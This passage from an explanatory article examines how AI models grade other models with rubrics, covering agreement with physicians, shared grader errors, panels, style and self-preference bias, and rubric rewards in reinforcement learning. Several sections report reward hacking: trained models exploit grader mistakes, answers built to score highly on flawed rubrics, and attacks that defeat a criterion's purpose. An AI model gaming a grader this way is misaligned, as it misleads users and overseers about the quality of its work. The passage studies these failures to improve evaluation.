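In two tests on HealthBench, AI graders agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of the physician-graded cases and got a macro F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on the full set and got 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians.

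Gemma and GPT-4.1 match physicians almost equally well, yet they seem to give the same model overall scores about 7 points apart. Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on the specific ones. There are no physician verdicts on the specific criteria, so we can't tell which grader is closer to physicians' judgment there.

Macro F1 also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a grader makes. Suppose that every criterion has one right verdict and that each physician reaches it 87% of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, which is close to the actual figure. An AI grader that is also right 87% of the time will agree with a physician just as often. But the physicians' mistakes may be scattered and largely cancel over thousands of answers. If the AI grader's mistakes all go the same way, for instance because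 it counts every vague warning as a clear one, they add up and distort the total.

Physicians disagree with one another, so even a perfect grader can't match all of them. A grader that beats the human figure may therefore only be more consistent than a single physician. If physicians share a mistaken belief, a grader that follows them will score better than one that is right.

Human disagreement can also make an AI grader look better than people when it isn't. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into a median and measure how well the grader matches it. The median is steadier than any one person's ratings, so the grader has an easier target than people do when they are compared with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest.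 The best AI graders from the original studies did worse than a person on all three tests, which covered summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

Even the fairer comparison can mislead when people disagree about an answer. Suppose three people give an answer 1, 3 and 5, so that the median is 3. An AI grader that gives every answer a 3 matches it exactly. The person who gave a 1 is compared with the median of the other two scores, which is 4, and is off by 3 points. The person who gave a 5 is also off by 3. The grader looks much better than either of them, though it would give any answer the same score. He et al. confirmed this effect by putting a held-out person in the AI grader's place. On disputed summaries of code, that person appeared to have the same advantage over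 the others as GPT-4 Turbo. HealthBench's figures avoid the problem with medians because they compare both the grader and the physicians with individual physicians' verdicts.

A strong correlation with human scores can also hide errors. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than those people's scores did with each other. However, it exaggerated the differences between models by rating the best too high and the worst too low.

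### Errors that graders share

Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI graders tend to be wrong in the same places, which makes them less likely to catch each other's mistakes. The researchers used collections of answers that people had already rated and took the 84 errors about which the classifier Jev was most confident. Three language models from different companies then judged the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For more expensive models from the same companies, the figure was 95%. The result was similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, where 86.5% of verdicts repeated the classifier's wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%.

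The AI graders agreed with each other more than they agreed with people on all seven collections that mainly used criteria with several levels. For one set of chatbot replies, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the human ratings.

Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. In the collections with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The human raters also followed each collection's original instructions, while the AI graders used rubrics that the researchers had written. On essays by language learners, 36.3% of the human ratings were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. The human raters may have followed a convention about how generously to mark learners that the AI graders' rubric did not mention. If so, a rubric that included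 this convention would fix much of the problem.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five AI models and three people scored 1,182 answers on three criteria. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

| Criterion | Two AI graders | An AI grader and a person | Two people |
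|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two criteria, the AI graders agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people, so their consensus reflects something other than what people were judging. The gap was smaller for task quality, where an answer either meets a requirement or doesn't.

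AI graders can also agree weakly with people because the human ratings are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI graders had an alpha of 0.41 for agreement on how comprehensive legal answers were, while three people had an alpha of 0.09. The AI graders' correlations with the people's average marks were only 0.16 to 0.33, and the study concludes that they were consistent with each other rather than with human judgement. But when people agree so little, their average is mostly noise, and by the usual formulas even an ideal grader would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

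### What a panel can correct

A common safeguard is to let a panel of AI graders vote or to average their scores. How much this helps depends on how closely their errors are related. If k graders have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models on a labelling task. The panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391 = 2.56. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

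Mukherjee and colleagues tested panels of AI graders on the Indian-language answers by comparing the graders' average scores with the average of two people's scores. The table gives approximate correlations, converted from the angles they report between sets of scores.

| Criterion | One AI grader | Five AI graders | Estimated limit for any number | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
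| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging the AI graders' scores helped considerably on all three criteria, but most of the benefit came from the first few graders. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that no panel of these models, however large, would match a person on the first two criteria. The gap is small, especially for hallucinations, but five AI graders were worth slightly less than one extra person, and averaging several people would raise the human figure too.

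Voting has a similar limit. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case in which a panel's combined verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member. A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which member is best. It also averages out random variation and reduces the effect of one model's strictness. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, a majority vote of five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference.

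Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests on medical questions, each of the three most similar pairs of graders was made up of models from two different companies.

A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a check for panels that judge facts. Where the graders tend to miss the same false claims, the check stops treating their approval as enough evidence and compares the claim with sources. Many judgements about quality can't be checked against a source, so people have to review them. They need to see a sample of the answers on which the panel agrees, as well as those on which it splits, because errors shared by the whole panel produce unanimous verdicts.

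## What happens when rubric scores rank and train models

Developers average rubric scores over many answers to rank models, and use the same scores as rewards when they train new ones. A ranking can be accurate despite many grading errors if the errors don't favour one of the models. Errors do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the grader scores too high by mistake.

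### When grading errors cancel out

Suppose Model A deserves an average of 62 points out of 100 and Model B deserves 60. The grader marks single answers too high or too low by about 20 points (the standard deviation of the errors). Over n questions, these errors largely cancel out, so a model's average is off by only about 20 ÷ √n points, or 0.6 points for 1,000 questions.

Suppose the grader also favors B's style and adds 3 points to each of B's answers. B's expected average rises to 63, and asking more questions only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

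| Questions | Chance that A ranks first, random errors only | Chance that A ranks first, B's style adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 13% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Errors distort a ranking in this way only if they depend on which model wrote the answer, as when a grader model scores its own answers too high.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) had AI models review the same scientific papers in a confident and a hesitant version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the confident version on clarity ten times as often as the hesitant one, GLM-4.7 five times as often and GPT-5.5 about twice as often. Three other models showed no significant preference, so much of the effect probably comes from the grader, though confident prose may also be a little clearer. The preference appeared even in reviewers whose individual scores fluctuated a lot. With a grader that has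 this preference, a chatbot that always sounds confident would benefit on every answer.

Graders can also favour AI writing in general. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), AI graders rated AI models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists', by 7.30 to 6.20 with one grader and 6.67 to 4.36 with another. The study's 25,139 expert ratings did not support this judgement.

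### Rankings that changed with the rubric or the grader

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper from Meta, shows how much a ranking can depend on the rubric. Ten models wrote missing sections of scientific papers, and GPT-5.6 graded them with three sets of rubrics. Scores are scaled so that the human author's original section gets 10. The table shows five of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets.

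| Model | Rubric set 1 | Rubric set 2 | Rubric set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained by Meta | 11.3 (1st) | 10.4 (joint 6th) | 9.6 (joint 1st) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 (2nd) | 11.2 (3rd) | 9.6 (joint 1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 (4th) | 10.3 (8th) | 9.0 (5th) |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 (5th) | 11.5 (1st) | 9.4 (joint 3rd) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 (9th) | 11.4 (2nd) | 8.5 (7th) |

Muse Spark 1.1 was ninth with one set of rubrics and second with another. GPT-5.6 graded its own work here, but self-preference alone can't explain why GPT-5.6 came first with one set and fifth with another. Some models' scores are only a tenth of a point apart, so small changes in rank mean little.

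Changing the grader can reverse a result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had graders compare, without a rubric, a small model's answers to science questions from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90.3%.

Sharing a rubric doesn't guarantee similar results either. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two AI graders and human experts used the same rubric to judge how non-obvious research questions were. GPT-5.5's questions won 82% of comparisons when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the grader, but 52% when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. Agreement between an AI grader and an expert was as low as 22%. This part of the study covered only 50 samples.

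### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on questions and receives a reward for each answer. In mathematics, a program can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended questions, developers can use the rubric score instead, usually kept between 0 and 1. A common method, called GRPO, repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
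2. An AI grader scores each answer with the question's rubric.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

If four answers about daily aspirin score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the first and less likely to produce answers like the last two. The program has no information about why the first answer did better. That answer may have warned about bleeding, listed twelve side effects or benefited from a grading mistake. Training reinforces whatever high-scoring answers tend to have in common, whether or not the rubric's author wanted it.

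*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why easy criteria attract a model. With a weighted sum, and leaving out penalties, the reward that a model can expect is:

**expected reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ**

Here w is a criterion's share of the total points and p is the probability that the model meets it. Suppose that judging the urgency correctly and reminding the user to drink water each carry 10% of the points. Raising the probability of the reminder from 20% to 100% is easy and adds 0.08 to the expected reward. Raising the probability of a correct judgement from 50% to 60% requires better medical reasoning and adds 0.01.

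### Reported gains

Rubric rewards have improved models on several tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. AI models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

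In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on some of HealthBench's questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

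Showing the grader a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two thirds of the total improvement. AI-written rubrics based on a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is safer evidence because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

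*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates rubrics from pairs of answers. The researchers give an AI model a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model writes criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken directly from the request, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and others are general principles, such as originality. The model then applies the rubric to the same pair, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer.

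The researchers used these rubrics to train a reward model, which supplies the judgements for training other models. It averaged 70.1% on tests of picking the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best rival of similar size. *OpenRubrics* reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on the reward model's choices raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while training with two rival reward models produced scores of 22.5 and 22.7. On IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, the score rose from 77.3 to 79.5. Both gains are modest, but the IFEval gain doesn't depend on an AI grader's opinion.

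### Higher scores, worse answers

The later paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that part of such gains can be illusory. The researchers trained a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The researchers counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three models rejected it.

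With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The most common error (33% of cases) was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The graders also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

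Several biases usually operate at once in such a run, so it is hard to tell which one the model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a grader to see when a model starts to exploit them.

A better grader doesn't help with qualities that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

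The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria about errors or things to avoid. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. This evidence is correlational, and AI models made all the judgements. But AI graders often favour longer answers, and here they preferred the untrained model's shorter ones.

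*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal using physicians' criteria. After rubric training, a small model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

Length was not the main cause, since cutting the answers by 42% left the consensus score about the same. Training with the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the loss, so the way the rubric added up its points was part of the problem.

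### When AI models write the rubric

Most training rubrics come from AI models, because experts can't write criteria for tens of thousands of questions. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested how a bad rubric affects a reward model. They trained two small reward models and gave them difficult pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. For each pair, the underlying model wrote five rubrics and GPT-5 rated their quality. The table shows how often the reward models picked the better answer on 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad rubric.

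| Rubric | Reward model based on Tulu 3 8B | Reward model based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |

A bad rubric lowered each model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, leaving both below chance. Some of this effect follows from the definition of quality, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The result for random rubrics is more relevant to everyday use, and in that case the good and bad rubrics roughly cancelled out. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could conclude that rubrics make no difference, even though some of them steer training the wrong way.

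Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, look for rubrics that reward dishonest answers. Their test contains 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. Each task has a certificate, hidden from the rubric's author, that lists what an answer may and may not claim. The test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and the evidence and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
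2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest one with the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against the certificate.

The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

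| Model that wrote the rubrics | Failures, 150 tasks | Failures, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
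| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |

The hard tasks are those on which the rubrics of at least two of three reference models had already failed, so only the middle column fairly represents the overall failure rate. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on the hard tasks, which suggests that the rubrics are at fault, not the questions. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant.

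The failure rates also depend on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that compared answers with the certificates. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 matched human verdicts in 38 of 40 cases, but the number of failures still depends partly on judgement. The tasks are deliberately unfair, and nobody trained a model on these rubrics, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong.

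### Meta's study of scientific writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* also tested whether AI graders recognise expert writing. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, with the pair shown in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which one graded. When GPT-5.6 designed a standard method for generating rubrics for this task, the replacement scored higher than the expert's section every time.

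These rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results from the paper. A model could score well by cramming a summary of the whole paper into each section, while the expert lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections. Training on such rubrics would encourage more AI slop, meaning fluent but low-quality writing.

The researchers changed the rubrics by revising the instructions that a model follows when it writes them. In each of seven rounds, another model, Kimi K2.6, received the current instructions, the gap between the experts' scores and the models' scores, and the cases where the expert had lost. It proposed new instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit kept it from simply adding demands. The later rubrics rewarded sections that were brief, kept to their own purpose and used carefully selected material.

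On five papers that the process had not used, the experts' average lead rose from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76. The whole trial used only 13 papers. Since the researchers selected instructions that made the experts win, the win doesn't prove that the rubrics measure quality; they might reward some habit of human authors that is unrelated to it. Against this explanation, the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers judged well written and only 0.37 for poorly written ones, although people wrote both. But with the second set of rubrics in the earlier ranking, eight of the ten models outscored the human originals, so even the improved rubrics did not reliably favour experts.

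The researchers then used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. After one round, it scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics but only 7.0 on the second, which they had written to expose its remaining faults. After another round of training, its lowest score on any of the three sets was 9.6, up from 8.1 before training and higher than any other model's. A similar method raised its score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9.

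As a side effect of the story training, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors, and the model used about ten times as many semicolons. When the researchers added a reward for matching the human authors on such features, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the score evidently did not reflect the difference.

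According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston of Meta announced the work in September, claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons by the researchers themselves, who preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These results are unlikely to be luck, but the researchers already knew which qualities the rubrics rewarded. They also never compared the trained model with an expert's original or with a leading model, so the comparisons show that it improved on a weak starting point, not that it writes as well as an expert.

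## Ways to make rubric grading more reliable

An evaluator can improve rubric grading before, during and after scoring, but each method addresses only some causes of variation. For example, rewording a criterion doesn't stop a grader from favouring its own answers, and adding graders doesn't supply a missing criterion. Some methods also make graders agree more without making the grades more accurate, so the most informative tests of these methods include human judgements.

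### Trying out the rubric before freezing it

People's criteria drift as they grade, as Shankar and colleagues found. If this happens during the real grading, early answers face a different standard from late ones. An evaluator can avoid that in four steps:

1. Write a draft from the request alone, with help from experts.
2. Grade a small sample of answers from several models.
3. Revise the criteria that caused trouble.
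4. Freeze the rubric and grade everything with it, including the sample.

For the third step, *RubricCraft* (2026) describes three problems to look for. A criterion is unfair if answers that do what the task asks still fail it. A rubric is incomplete if answers differ in an important way that no criterion covers. A criterion doesn't discriminate if every answer in the sample gets the same verdict, but this is only a warning sign. For example, every sampled answer about daily aspirin may mention bleeding, but the criterion that checks for it should stay because a later answer may leave it out.

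Revising a rubric to fit one sample of answers risks the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues warn about. Grading a second sample before finalizing the rubric would help show whether the new criteria also suit other answers.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool for this kind of revision. An AI model compares about a quarter of all pairs of texts and gives reasons for each choice. Attune turns the reasons into criteria, assigns scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible, and works out rules that describe each score. The user can then move a text to another score, add or remove criteria, or edit a rule, and Attune rescores the texts to fit. Users can also score some texts themselves and see how often Attune's scores match theirs.

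The researchers compared Attune with an ordinary grading prompt on three collections that experts had scored. The table shows the percentage of scores that exactly matched the experts'.

| Material | Prompt, task description | Attune, task description | Prompt, scoring rules | Attune, scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 patient records, scored 1 to 4 | 36 | 60 | 78 | 86 |
| 500 school essays, scored 1 to 6 | 12 | 18 | 41 | 58 |
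| 500 product search results, scored 0 to 2 | 54 | 56 | 56 | 62 |

Attune did better in every comparison, but for the patients and the essays, adding written scoring rules to the ordinary prompt helped more than switching to Attune without them. The researchers translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand, which may account for some of its lead in the last column.

Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation then tried the tool. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted between one and three, mostly at the start. Each recorded only three to eight scores of their own. With eight scores, one changed verdict moves the match rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a set this small can reveal a serious problem but can't confirm that the rubric works.

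Attune finds criteria by comparing texts, so it can't find a criterion about something that all of them leave out. If no answer about aspirin mentions stomach ulcers, for example, no comparison will lead to a criterion about ulcers. Experts who draft criteria before seeing any answers can fill such gaps. Several of the experts felt reassured that Attune's list was complete when a criterion they had added applied to none of the texts, but this is weak evidence because Attune would have missed such a criterion even if it mattered. Chopra and colleagues also warn that tidy criteria and rules can create a false sense of objectivity, since they come from an AI model's explanations of its choices, which may not give the real reasons for them.

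### Examples that mark the boundary

Examples can show graders where the line between "met" and "not met" falls. A criterion might be "States that daily aspirin can cause serious bleeding". An answer that mentions dangerous stomach bleeding clearly meets it, and one that mentions only "some risks" clearly doesn't, but graders may differ on "aspirin can make you bleed more easily". If the rubric includes that sentence with a verdict and a reason, all the graders can follow the same ruling.

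Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether graded examples improve a model's grading of university students' answers to chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash gave 819 verdicts without examples, then repeated them with five graded answers as examples, selected to balance the two verdicts. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

On a set of chatbot replies, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points for two graders but raised it by 2.1 for a third. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that examples can help one model and hurt another. Evaluators should therefore test examples with the grader they plan to use. Neither test by Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately used borderline examples, which might help more.

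### Auditing a rubric against human preferences

A clear rubric can still reward the wrong things. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit rubrics that apply to many different requests, using pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one. They check four properties:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion covers one observable thing and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability:** whether different graders, repeated runs and paraphrased criteria give similar results.
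- **Preference fit:** whether a grader with the rubric picks the answers that people preferred.
- **Robustness:** whether an answer can score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose.

To improve preference fit, the researchers score both answers in each pair on every criterion and keep only the criteria on which the preferred answer scores higher often enough. For example, the two answers may often score differently on brevity, but if the preferred answer scores higher only half the time, brevity is a poor guide to what people want.

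Selecting criteria this way raised graders' accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four collections and three graders. Five other methods of producing rubrics scored between 67.5% and 68.7%, so the selection mainly brought a weak rubric up to the level of the others. The smallest grader, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the improved rubric than with none. The graders also agreed with each other slightly less (alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.499), although their choices matched people's more often.

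To test whether a criterion is robust, one AI model reads it and writes an answer intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which doesn't see the score, confirms the violation. Editing the criteria, for instance by stating what not to reward, cut the success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement among graders. These rates are approximate, because people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations in a sample.

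High agreement did not protect a rubric from these attacks. Two of the rival rubrics had similar alphas, 0.58 and 0.56, but attacks succeeded 33% of the time against one and 52% against the other. Attacks succeeded only 30% of the time against the rubric with the lowest agreement, an alpha of 0.32.

Human preferences are also an imperfect standard. If people chose longer answers because they looked thorough, a criterion that rewards length would pass the audit. Roy and colleagues also exclude rubrics for safety rules, which are meant to apply even when people would prefer otherwise.

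### A fixed checklist with quoted evidence

Once the rubric is frozen, graders can still interpret it differently from one answer to the next. Hong and colleagues address this with RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. An AI model turns the rubric into a checklist, usually of 20 items, with rules for what counts as evidence. Every answer then faces the same checklist.
2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supplies short quotations. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the answer.
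3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the results to the human scale. This corrects for a grader that is too harsh, too lenient or too fond of middle scores.

The table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The middle column shows the results of using only the third stage, with ordinary overall marks.

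| Material | Overall mark | Overall mark, adjusted to human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays based on sources | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On both sets of essays, the checklist and evidence added about twice as much improvement as adjusting the overall marks did. On the other two sets, the adjustment alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement. RULERS also needs enough human scores, and it did slightly worse than adjusted overall marks when it had 100 scored summaries instead of 200.

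Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, less than removing either of the other two stages. Quotations may still be useful because they let a person check a verdict quickly. But the program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the answer, not that they support the verdict, and a grader cannot quote a warning that the answer leaves out.

RULERS was also less sensitive to reordering and paraphrasing of the rubric than methods that used its raw text. Some of this stability probably comes from the adjustment to human scores, which brings the scores from each version of the rubric towards the same scale. The grading models were all from 2024, and newer ones may need less help to apply a rubric consistently. RULERS can't fix a poor rubric, since a vague criterion can become an equally vague checklist item.

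### Measuring agreement on each criterion

An overall agreement figure can hide criteria that graders can't apply, so Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software reports agreement for each criterion. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference verdict on factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four qualities, such as helpfulness, that were rated on ordered scales, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. An evaluator who saw these results might describe the scale levels more precisely or use fewer of them.

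In another test, two graders judged research reports against 931 criteria. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing things or going into depth.

Agreement figures need to be corrected for chance here too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases where AI graders gave mostly identical verdicts but their chance-corrected agreement was near or below zero.

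Autorubric also lets a grader reply "cannot assess" instead of guessing, though the evaluator then has to decide how to count that reply. Suppose an answer meets a 5-point criterion and fails a 2-point one, and the grader can't assess a 3-point one. Skipping the third criterion gives 5 out of 7, or 71%. Counting it as zero gives 50%, and giving it half credit gives 65%.

None of these features makes up for a weak grader. On the chatbot conversations, Autorubric's default safeguards, which include graded examples and shuffled options, raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with using none. With the safeguards, Gemini's accuracy was 60.4%, GPT's was 51.0% and Llama's was 19.4%, so the choice of model mattered far more. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

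### Dropping criteria on which graders disagree

If graders can't agree on a criterion, an evaluator can simply remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, automate this by giving each criterion a score:

**measurability = (answers on which all graders agree + 1) ÷ (answers graded + 2)**

In the strictest version, a criterion stays only if it scores at least 0.80. For example, if the graders all agree on 9 of 10 answers, the criterion scores 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 and stays, but if they all agree on only 7, it scores 0.67 and is dropped. The method needs at least three graders but no human grades.

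On the legal tasks in JudgmentBench, dropping the low-scoring criteria raised the AI graders' agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. However, the remaining criteria were easier, and people would probably also agree more with one another without the hardest ones. The AI graders were still more lenient, passing 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, while the human graders passed 47.1%.

Dropping criteria can also make a rubric less valid. In two sets of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria and 81 of 195. If it removes "Explains whether the benefits outweigh the risks for this patient" and keeps "Mentions bleeding", graders will agree more, but the score will be less useful. Measurability correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well legal criteria matched human verdicts. The correlation was higher on the financial tasks (0.558 and 0.589), but the reference verdicts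 there came from AI models.

An expert should review each criterion before the evaluator removes it from the rubric. If the criterion covers something essential, the evaluator can rewrite it or give it to human graders instead.

### Does more agreement make grades more accurate?

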